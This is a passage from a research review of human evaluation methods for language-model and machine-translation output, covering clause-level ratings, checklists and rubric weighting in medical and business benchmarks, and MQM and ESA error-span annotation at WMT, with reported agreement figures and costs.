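The standard deviation rose by 30 to 40%, close to the 41% expected from averaging half as many independent judgements. By the same rule, clause scores for the article summaries should become less consistent than whole-summary scores once raters judge fewer than about 38% of the clauses. In the data, this happened at 30%. For the stories, clause scores remained more consistent even when raters judged only a tenth of the clauses, which is slightly better than the rule predicts.

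Krishna and colleagues warn that this shortcut may not suit summaries with very few errors, because a random selection can easily miss a single bad sentence like the one about ibuprofen.

### When sentence checks reverse the result

In *TN-Eval*, Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared detailed checks with Likert ratings on the notes that therapists write after a session. They took 50 counselling conversations from a public collection and obtained three notes on each, one from a therapist and two from language models. Nine other therapists evaluated the notes, with two evaluations per note.

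The researchers had listed, with the help of five therapists, what each part of a note should contain, such as symptoms, homework and plans for later sessions. For completeness, evaluators ticked the items that a note covered. For conciseness, they matched each sentence to an item or marked it as unnecessary. For faithfulness, they looked for support for each sentence in the transcript and marked errors as invented or misinterpreted. They also rated all three qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows the evaluators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

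| Quality | Detailed checks | Likert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Alpha corrects for chance, so averaging can't inflate it the way averaging shrinks a standard deviation. But the detailed column measures agreement on single items and sentences, while the Likert column measures agreement on whole notes. Therapists might agree that nearly every note states why the client came and hardly any includes a test result, which would raise alpha without showing that they agree about which note is more complete.

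Most Likert ratings for conciseness and faithfulness were also close to 5, which lowers alpha for the same reason that a dominant label lowers kappa. Completeness ratings varied more, so low variation doesn't explain their alpha of 0.08. Two therapists who rated the same note for completeness typically differed by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale.

The two formats also disagreed about which notes were more faithful.

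| Author of the note | Faithfulness, sentence checks (%) | Faithfulness, 1 to 5 | Listed items covered (%) | Overall acceptance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 87.0 | 4.43 | 29.5 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 | 4.68 | 39.7 | 3.34 |
| Mistral Large V2 | 71.8 | 4.90 | 38.1 | 3.73 |

The models' notes were more faithful than the therapists' notes by Likert rating but much less faithful by sentence checks. The sentence checks are more credible because evaluators had to find the supporting passage rather than rely on an impression. Shah and colleagues suspect that the models' fluent writing influenced the ratings. The models' notes covered more of what a note should contain, which may partly justify their higher overall acceptance. But a clinic that relied on overall acceptance would have chosen notes in which about three in ten sentences were wrong or unsupported.

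*TN-Eval* describes the test as blind in one place but states in another that the therapists were told the source of each note. If they did know, their opinions of AI could have affected the scores. That wouldn't easily explain the reversal, because the same opinions should have affected both formats.

### Yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, uses criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that physicians wrote 48,562 of them. The survey also covers work by Mallinar and co-authors (2026) on replacing Likert rubrics with yes-or-no items. For the back-pain question, the Likert item "How complete is this answer, from 1 to 5?" might become "Does it warn against ibuprofen?" and "Does it list the signs that call for a doctor?"

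If raters then agree more, the reason must be the more specific questions or the averaging of many answers, not a finer scale.

People can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a response met one of 34 general criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore a little below 0.4.

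The physicians were similarly strict. Differences between them accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the remaining 81.8% to how physicians react to particular cases. But that remainder must also include real differences between responses, because some meet a criterion and others don't.

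Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers might therefore raise agreement by describing the patient's situation more fully, but the improvement would probably be small because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Checklists and ratings of the same answers

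*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because the same people used several formats on the same answers. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe and, for each question they wrote, a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would do. Six language models answered every question, and two experts evaluated each answer.

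The experts rated five qualities, including reasoning and communication, from 1 to 5. They also ranked the six answers and marked each checklist item with one of three values (hit, partial hit or miss) instead of the usual two.

| Format | Correlation between two evaluators' scores | Rank correlation between two evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Average of five ratings | 0.29 | 0.35 |
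| Direct ranking | | 0.34 |

Averaging more judgements doesn't explain much of the checklist's advantage here, because five ratings and 5 to 10 items are similar numbers. However, the five ratings of an answer were correlated, each at 0.63 to 0.82 with the average of the others. If all five partly reflect one general impression, averaging them cancels little of the error in that impression. Checklist items cover separate points, so a mistake on one is less likely to affect the rest.

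The advantage is smaller in the last column, which uses ranks and so removes the effect of harsh and generous evaluators. The two kinds of correlation aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the checklist helped partly by reducing differences in strictness. On average, the six models came out in the same order under all three formats.

The checklist also specified in advance what a good answer had to include. Two evaluators can agree about whether an answer mentions a works council without agreeing that it should. To measure how much experts agree about what matters, researchers would need to ask several experts to write separate checklists for the same question, then compare the resulting scores.

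Whoever writes the checklist can have a large effect on the results. Arnal and colleagues asked the checklist writers to write ideal answers to 33 questions, and other experts judged these without knowing the source. The answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, while the best model met 61.9% across all the questions. But the same people wrote the answers and the checklists, and they had revised each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a test model met no more than 60% of the items. Evaluators ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, so the human answers were probably better, but the checklist may exaggerate the gap.

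Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians check the answers. The answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. Either most of the physicians left out a great deal that mattered, or the lists included more than a good answer needs, so a low percentage on a long checklist doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad. The same two explanations are possible for the therapists' notes in *TN-Eval*, which covered 29.5% of the listed items.

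### Criteria that nobody wrote

Teachers debated the use of checklists long before anyone used them to evaluate chatbots. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, points out that any list of criteria is a selection from a much larger pool. Published lists for marking essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had once assembled more than 50 and could have added more. Markers sometimes notice something crucial that isn't on the list, but under the rules they can't count it towards the grade.

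Sadler suggests testing a list of criteria by looking for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that does well on every criterion but isn't very good. The second case is more worrying for a medical checklist, because an answer could meet all five items in the back-pain example and still include a dangerous sentence about some other drug.

Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by improving the lists. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues found that short lists missed essential content and very long ones spread attention over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so they settled on 30. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a way to learn new criteria from experts' comments on drafts. One list for research proposals began with five criteria and gained others from the comments, including organisation and how well the proposal drew together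 earlier research. The longer lists covered more of what experts considered important, but in some fields they also included more unnecessary items. A language model made both assessments, so they are weaker evidence than a check by the experts.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends borrowing the idea of content validity from educational testing. In one established method, a panel judges whether each item is essential, and researchers calculate a score from the panel's agreement. This can identify items to remove, but it won't find missing items if the panel votes only on existing ones. Raters who mark errors freely in the text don't depend on a fixed list of items.

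### Adding up the items

According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), the usual formula for combining the items is

score = total points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Some criteria can have negative points, which lower the score if the answer does something harmful. In the first section, the two answers about back pain tied on an unweighted checklist. Here is the same checklist with invented weights and one added item.

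| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar drugs | 10 | No | Yes |
| Lists the signs that call for a doctor | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends heat | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends gentle movement | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says how long recovery takes | 2 | Yes | No |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −10 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 5/25 = 20% | 23/25 = 92% |

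The weights break the tie by a wide margin, but they are not derived from the data. With a penalty of 2 instead of 10, Answer A would score 52%. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical test, criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one item is worth more than another. It proposes taking criteria from clinical guidelines instead.

The criteria seem fairly sound. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model, with manual checks, to compare 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related test, with medical guidelines. Guidelines supported 89% of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28 of them. For *PRBench* (2025), a test on law and finance, experts gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Both results support the choice of criteria more than the number of points given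 to each. For example, a guideline may advise patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, but it won't specify whether including that advice should earn three times as many points as including a list of warning signs.

Sadler's deeper objection is that overall quality may not be the sum of scores on separate criteria. Markers sometimes judge work brilliant though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre though it does well on all of them. Many then adjust the separate scores until the total matches their overall judgement, which makes the scores look more independent than they are. Criteria can also overlap, so the same strength or weakness may count twice. Sadler developed these points in conversations with academics and doesn't measure how often criterion scores conflict with overall judgements.

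Some measurements from medical training are consistent with this. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, instructors assessed 144 trainees with a checklist, a nine-item competency scale and an overall rating. The checklist had poor reliability, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.85 for the competency scale. Other studies of simulated medical care have found checklists about as reliable as overall ratings, so this result isn't entirely typical. Watching someone treat an emergency is also quite different from reading a page of advice.

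One response is to change the formula. Zheng and colleagues object that simple percentages reward answers that get a few scattered things right. They give no credit for the first nine criteria out of 30, a cut-off based on the physicians' average of about ten:

score = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than ten

An answer that meets 12 criteria gets 14% instead of 40%. The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% with the new formula. The cut-off doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. An answer that met every criterion except a warning about ibuprofen would still score 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can't reflect how dangerous an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to later work.

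A stricter rule would fail any answer that fails one item. This works well for a single critical danger but badly for a long list. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the mistakes are independent, about 60% of good answers will pass all ten. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found a similar effect with a language model as the judge. Adding ten checks cut the share of answers it passed, among those people had labelled faithful, from 80.6% to 41.2%, and raised the share of bad answers it caught from 88.1% to 95.0%.

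### What the detail costs

Experts took about five hours to evaluate the six answers to each *EuroExec* question, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours. That time includes the ratings and rankings as well as the checklists. In *TN-Eval*, each evaluation of a therapy note cost $190, almost as much as having a therapist write one ($206). Checklists also take time to create. Zheng and colleagues needed 141 physicians to build their cases, and about 42% of the criteria they wrote applied to only one case.

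For a developer who only wants to compare systems, the money may be better spent on rating more texts. Suppose the true faithfulness of summaries from one system varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the rating noise that Krishna and colleagues found for the stories gives

whole summary: 20² + 18.5² ≈ 742

clause by clause: 20² + 6.8² ≈ 446

The ratio is about 1.7, so 100 summaries judged by clause would give as precise an average as 166 judged whole. If judging by clause takes more than 1.7 times as long per summary, scoring whole summaries takes less total time to estimate the system's average equally precisely. Raters have to read the original in either case, so judging by clause adds proportionally less time when the original is long.

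This calculation assumes that both formats measure the same thing, which the therapists' ratings of faithfulness give some reason to doubt.

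## Marking errors in the text, in translation and elsewhere

Raters can mark errors directly in the text without a checklist. Researchers call this span annotation and have tested it most thoroughly in machine translation. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has compared translation systems since 2006 by asking people to judge their output. Its organisers have changed the procedure several times as systems improved and the remaining errors became harder to see.

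Translations are easier to judge than most long texts in one respect, because the source text determines what they have to convey. A rater can look for wrong or missing meaning without first deciding what a good answer should contain.

### From ranking to marked errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) cover most of this history.

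| From | Procedure | What a rater does | Main reason for adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Adequacy and fluency | Scores meaning and readability on five-point scales | |
| 2008 | Ranking | Puts two or more translations in order | Less effort and better agreement |
| 2017 | Direct Assessment (DA) | Gives a score from 0 to 100 | Apparently more consistent raters |
| 2021 | Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error with a category and a severity | Untrained raters missed differences that professionals saw |
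| 2024 | Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks errors with a severity only, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | MQM is slow and needs trained experts |
| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Does the same for several translations on one screen | Less noise and less rereading |

Ranking makes a system look worse if it happens to appear beside strong rivals. DA avoids this by giving each translation its own score. The organisers also relied on a 2013 study which suggested that a continuous scale evens out differences between raters, although Belz and Kow found no consistent advantage of that kind in their experiments. In 2022 WMT added descriptions of what the points on the scale mean, and agreement rose.

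WMT used MQM mainly for a separate contest between programs that score translations automatically, where the programs' scores are compared against very reliable human judgements. MQM never fully replaced DA, and ESA then became the usual method for the main contest. The 2025 data cover 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

### One passage, two scores

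Suppose a leaflet tells patients, "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine. It can cause bleeding. If you are unsure, ask your doctor." A program translates it as, "Take ibuprofen with this medicine. It can cause bleedings. If you are unsure ask your doctor." A rater might mark this invented example as follows.

| Error | MQM category and severity | MQM points | ESA mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not" is missing | Accuracy, major | 5 | Major |
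| "bleedings" | Fluency (grammar), minor | 1 | Minor |
| No comma after "unsure" | Fluency (punctuation), minor | 0.1 | Minor |
| Score | | 6.1 (0 is best) | The rater's own judgement, perhaps 20 out of 100 |

In MQM, a formula turns the marks into a score. Freitag and colleagues asked raters to mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, so a segment's score runs from 0 to 25. In ESA, raters mark the errors and then choose the score themselves, with the marks in view. Marking first is meant to make them notice the errors before they decide on a score. The ESA tutorial tells raters to give 20 to a translation in which a dog "stayed inside" when it should have run outside, and 80 to one in which it "walked" outside. Under DA, a rater would read the leaflet and give a score without marking errors first.

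The weight of 5 for a major error is partly a statistical choice. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems. Kocmi and colleagues later checked this weight using ESA, in which raters both mark errors and give a score. They looked for the weights that best matched the raters' scores and found that a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

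That ratio is an average over many kinds of text. A leaflet with five clumsy phrases would get 5 points, the same as one whose only error was a reversed warning about ibuprofen. Some versions of MQM include a third severity, critical, for errors like the reversed warning. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on context, and they expected raters to disagree about it.

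The formula also adds up errors without adjusting for the length of the text. If the leaflet repeated the same three sentences, its MQM score would double to 12.2, while an ESA rater could still give it 20.

### What professional translators saw

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to the output of top systems from WMT's 2020 contest, along with several human translations of the same texts. Three raters assessed each of 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. The researchers also collected plain scores from 0 to 6, separately from crowdworkers and from a different group of professionals. The table shows where some of the ten translations in each language pair ranked.

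| Translation | WMT's official scores | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (free paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
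| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

For Chinese to English, the official scores correlated negatively with the MQM scores. The official raters for that pair were crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference translation and didn't see the Chinese. For German, the official raters were a mix of researchers and translators.

The professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters placed one of the human translations, Human P, last. Its writers had reworded existing translations as freely as they could, but the professionals could see that it was correct. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less skilled raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

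All of these systems are long out of date. The finding that machines trailed people in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison of rating methods still matters.

### The method or the people

The new rankings can't be credited to MQM alone, because the study replaced WMT's raters with professionals as well as changing the task. Professionals who simply scored the translations from 0 to 6 produced almost exactly the same ranking as MQM, while crowdworkers using the same scale did not. Most of the change in the rankings therefore came from the change of raters.

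The average scores show how much the crowdworkers missed. Their averages for the ten German translations ran from 4.85 to 5.31, a range of 0.46. The professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide, because they rated the machine translations much lower than the crowdworkers did.

Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM still separates close systems better than a plain scale. Their example is two Chinese-to-English systems, Tencent and DiDi, which were 0.04 apart on the professionals' 0-to-6 scale but 0.29 apart on MQM, with averages of 5.19 and 5.48. But MQM scores cover a wider range, so the improvement is small. The gap between the two systems is 9% of the distance between the best and worst translation on the plain scale and 12% on MQM. The two methods agreed less about individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

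The same method can also give very different results with different raters. Kocmi and colleagues hired ten experienced MQM raters to mark translations that WMT's MQM raters had already marked. The new group found 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for WMT's group.

Developers can use marked errors, whoever marks them, to see what kinds of mistakes a system makes, which they can't see from scores alone. In the MQM data, for example, mistranslated words and phrases accounted for most of the major errors, and human translators added unsupported material more often than the machines did. But MQM needs a lot of data to rank systems reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimate that it takes about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. They got more accurate results by rating three sentences from each of many documents than by rating fewer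 documents in full, much as Steen and Markert found with summaries.

### Leaving out the categories

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA so that raters still mark errors but don't have to categorize them, which is the most demanding part of MQM. MQM raters can cost twice as much per hour as translators, and for some languages there are hardly any.

A test of ESA repeated part of WMT's 2023 English-to-German evaluation, with 12 systems and one human translation. Translators and bilingual speakers used ESA, and experienced MQM raters used MQM. Both groups repeated the task two months later.

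| Measure | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 s | 49 s |
| Different raters: correlation between scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Different raters: rank correlation | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Same rater two months later: correlation between scores | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same rater two months later: rank correlation | 0.15 | 0.21 |

ESA was faster than MQM, and its scores agreed better in three of the four comparisons. The paper's text reports higher agreement for ESA throughout, but its figures show higher agreement for MQM in the last row. The figures for different raters also favour ESA unfairly. Both rounds of ESA used the same software, but the researchers compared their own MQM raters with WMT's, who had used other software, seen the translations in a different order and marked over six times as many errors.

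Kocmi and colleagues compared each method's rankings with those from WMT's original MQM data. Of the 78 possible pairs among 13 translations, ESA and the new MQM ratings each ordered 74 the same way as the original data. DA did clearly worse and placed the human translation below the top group. The researchers had no timings or repeat ratings for DA, so they could not test how long it takes or how consistent it is.

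They also planted obvious errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, such as "squirrels tense" at the end of a sentence about a meeting. ESA raters marked only 56% of these, compared with 76% for MQM raters. But ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time, so they often noticed the nonsense without marking it. This helps explain why rankings based on ESA scores were more accurate than rankings based on ESA marks alone. A developer who wants a list of errors to fix has more reason to prefer MQM.

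### Letting a program mark first

If finding errors is the slow part, a program could mark likely errors and people could correct its marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried this with GEMBA, which uses GPT-4 to find translation errors. Raters could delete, change or add marks before they gave a score.

The number of marks rose from 0.45 to 1.63 per segment, and the time per mark fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, so the main benefit was more detail for about the same money. Raters also agreed more with each other, but partly because they all started from the same marks.

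The danger is that raters rely on GEMBA's marks and stop looking for errors themselves. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan found no sign that raters made fewer corrections as the work went on. But when GEMBA marked nothing, the raters also marked nothing 89% of the time, as they would if they had simply trusted the program. The researchers conclude that a developer could skip such segments and save up to 24% of the budget with almost no effect on the rankings. Both GEMBA and the raters who used it ranked GPT-4's own translations first, and the researchers warn against using one model both to write translations and to mark them.

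### Seeing several translations at once

A rater who sees one translation at a time may mark an error in one and overlook the same error in the next. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators do MQM both on one translation at a time, as is usual, and on two side by side. In a third, simpler task, the same translators rated which of two translations was better on a five-step scale, without marking errors.

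| Measure | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which is better, Chinese to English (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on which is better, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Errors shared by both translations that a rater marked in both, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | |
| Same, English to German | 45% | 79% | |

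Raters became far more consistent in marking shared errors. Their consistency also improved, though by less, on pairs of systems that had not appeared together. Agreement between raters rose much less overall, and the increase was large only with side-by-side MQM for German. The raters had done ordinary MQM a year earlier, so extra experience may account for some of the gains.

The simple choice cost about a third less than MQM and led to nearly the same conclusions. All three methods ranked the same system higher in nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth the simple choice showed no significant difference. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, so this was a fairly hard test.

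*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to more than two translations. Raters see several translations of a document side by side, mark major and minor errors, and score each translation in steps of five. Each range of scores has a description. For example, 25 to 40 means that the translation needs a major rewrite. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems, along with a human translation.

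| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Showing three translations at a time worked best, with 31% less time per segment and slightly closer scores. One reason is that raters read the source once instead of three times. They also marked fewer errors when they saw more translations, which may partly explain why they worked faster. This runs against one argument for the method, that an error in one translation helps people find it in the others. The human translation moved from fifth place with one translation on screen to third with three, so the display can affect the ranking of close competitors. A strong translation also slightly lowered the scores of the others on the same screen.

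WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of the largest changes to that year's contest, along with a plan to have people judge nearly every system instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones. WMT planned to cover 23 language pairs, whereas the experiment with contrastive ESA had covered only one. As in ordinary ESA, raters record each error's severity but not its category, so anyone who wants to know what kinds of error they found will have to classify the errors afterwards.

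In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used automatic scores to pick the best of many machine translations. Their program chose text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian where the task called for Kazakh. Such mistakes illustrate why WMT still pays people to judge translations. But the organisers couldn't get human judgements for English to Korean, according to WMT's page on automated evaluation (2026). The automated evaluation contest uses the new human marks as its standard, and one of its tasks reduces them to a yes or no on whether a segment has no errors.

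Many translation researchers still use none of these methods. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), which describes the software that WMT used in 2026, examined 82 papers on translation models from a 2025 conference and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### A second reading

If raters miss errors, someone could check their marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts that already had MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The original marks came from the translator now reviewing them, another translator or a program, and the reviewers didn't know which. Percentages in the table are shares of the original marks.

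| Source of the marks | Language pair | Deleted | Kept unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | Chinese to English | 11% | 81% | 30% |
| Same person | English to German | 10% | 83% | 41% |
| Another translator | Chinese to English | 25% | 62% | 59% |
| Another translator | English to German | 21% | 67% | 55% |
| Program | Chinese to English | 29% | 48% | 174% |
| Program | English to German | 25% | 48% | 202% |

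When professionals who did MQM regularly reviewed their own annotations, they found at least three new errors for every ten they had marked before. Even a careful first reading therefore misses many errors.

Riley and colleagues also tested whether people trusted existing marks too much. In one document per language pair, they planted false marks by labelling one or two words as major errors when none of three earlier raters had marked them. Translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8% of them. A second reader is therefore better at adding missed errors than at removing false marks.

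The second reading made independent raters agree more often on which of two translations was better, with agreement for German rising from 57% to 66%. But it roughly doubles the work when the first marks come from a person. Starting from a program's marks took slightly less time than starting from nothing and still improved agreement.

### Six minutes instead of 34 seconds

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that WMT's raters work too fast. They collected new judgements of eight Russian translations for each of 497 segments from WMT's 2024 contest. Thirteen professional translators used a new method, RATE, which has about ten error categories, five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. In-house raters with good English judged the same translations using ESA.

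| Measure | WMT's ESA data | ESA, in-house raters | RATE, professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 s | 2 min 28 s | 6 min 19 s |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Statistically distinct groups among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The in-house raters found five times as many errors as WMT's raters, using nominally the same method. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the choice of method. Their evidence supports this, but the in-house raters also had more examples in their instructions and saw all eight translations together, which may have helped. The professional translators spent more time than the in-house raters but found only slightly more major errors, so most of the additional errors they found were minor.

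RATE's marks covered 90% of the errors in WMT's data, while WMT's marks covered only 21% of RATE's. Two features of the calculation exaggerate this contrast, so it doesn't prove that the professionals saw everything WMT's raters saw and much more. An overlap of a single character counts as a match, so people who mark more text will match more by chance. And a segment with no marks in the data to be covered counts as 100% covered, which must have happened often with WMT's 0.65 errors per segment. The 21% is also about as high as it could be. If every WMT mark had matched exactly one of RATE's, the coverage would have been 14% (WMT's 0.65 errors per segment divided by RATE's 4.66).

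More marks aren't necessarily better either. RATE's lowest severity is for flaws that even native speakers might overlook, and no outside standard shows which marks were right. The better evidence for RATE is that it separated the systems more clearly. It also showed a difference that a single score would hide, with the human translation ranking first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine translations. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight, but it came fifth in both WMT's scores and RATE's overall scores.

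### Why people mark different words

The main objection to span annotation is that two people rarely mark the same spans. Riley and colleagues measured agreement with a character-level F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap. If one person marked "ibuprofen is safe" and another marked "ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin", for example, they would score 0.61. Professional translators still averaged only 0.31 to 0.35.

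Even the same rater often marks different errors when repeating the task. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters did so after two months, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped at all with the ones they had marked before, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed category.

Disagreement about where an error begins and ends explains little of this, because Kocmi and colleagues counted any overlap as a match. Missed errors explain much more. If every mark is correct but each rater notices any given error only 30% of the time, a second rater will mark just 30% of the first rater's errors, and their F1 will be 0.30.

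The second readings allow a rough test of this explanation. They produced a net increase of about 20 to 35% in the number of marks. If missed errors were the only problem, F1 should have risen from 0.31 to about 0.39 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to about 0.43 for English to German. It rose to 0.36 and 0.39, respectively. Missed errors therefore seem to account for a large part, but not all, of the disagreement.

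Some of the remaining disagreement is real difference of opinion. Translators deleted about twice as many of another translator's marks as of their own. One person may find a phrase awkward that another finds natural, without either being careless. Oversights and differences of opinion are hard to tell apart in practice, since a missing mark looks the same whether the rater didn't see the problem or didn't think it was one.

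Low agreement matters most when someone uses the individual marks. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an attempt to train a translation model to find errors from human marks alone. The model improved only slightly, and its developers suspect that inconsistent marks were the cause.

### Why the rankings can still be right

Averages can be accurate even when individual marks are not. Suppose system X makes four errors per segment and system Y makes three, and raters notice 30% of both. They will mark an average of 1.2 errors for X and 0.9 for Y. On any one segment, chance can easily reverse the order. But if the number of marks varies as it would for independent random events, the standard error of the difference after 1,000 segments is

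√((1.2 + 0.9) / 1000) ≈ 0.046

The gap of 0.3 is more than six times as large, so Y will almost certainly rank higher. This is how Kocmi and colleagues' ESA raters could cover only 29% of the errors in WMT's MQM data and still put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order.

The argument fails if raters notice a different share of each system's errors. If X writes more smoothly and raters catch only 20% of its errors, they will mark 0.8 errors for X and 0.9 for Y, and X will look better however many segments they read. Hosking and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen, since crowdworkers missed errors in answers that sounded authoritative. A stable ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because raters who miss the same errors can produce the same wrong order every time. The 2020 rankings misplaced the free paraphrase in this way, and only the professionals recognised it as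 good.

### Marking errors outside translation

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to text with no source to check against. It introduced SCARECROW, a scheme for marking errors in paragraphs of news written by people and by language models. Crowdworkers chose from ten kinds of error, including repetition, incoherence, bad arithmetic and violations of common sense. For each error, they rated its severity and explained it in their own words. The researchers developed the categories from what ordinary readers noticed in trial rounds, so that marking errors wouldn't require experts.

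The project collected more than 41,000 marked spans, which showed that larger models made fewer commonsense errors but no fewer arithmetic errors. The models are now old, but the example shows why developers might want error categories that ESA leaves out.

Ten people marked each paragraph, which is one way to miss fewer errors. If each person independently notices an error 30% of the time, the chance that at least one person catches it is 66% with three people and 97% with ten. Adding people also raises the cost and the number of marks that only one person would defend.

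Omissions are harder to mark outside translation. ESA raters can compare the translation with the source and click a "missing" tag when something has been left out. If an answer about back pain never mentions ibuprofen, there are no wrong words to mark, and a rater without a source or checklist has to notice the omission unprompted.

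## Training experiments with coarse and detailed feedback

Developers can use marked spans, checklists and separate scores to train a model as well as to evaluate one, and training is another way to test whether the detail is worth collecting. If the detail contains real information about quality, a model trained on it should write better answers than one trained on plain choices, even if raters disagree about exactly which words to mark. But a poor result may only mean that the training method made poor use of good feedback. Whitfill and Slocum's experiments with prices changed how much each comparison counted, while most of the experiments in this section change which part of a text, or which quality, the feedback covers.

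### Rewards during the answer

Ordinary RLHF gives one score to a whole answer, so the training procedure has to work out which parts of the answer affected the score. This problem is called credit assignment. The procedure can only solve it statistically, from the scores of many answers with and without similar sentences.

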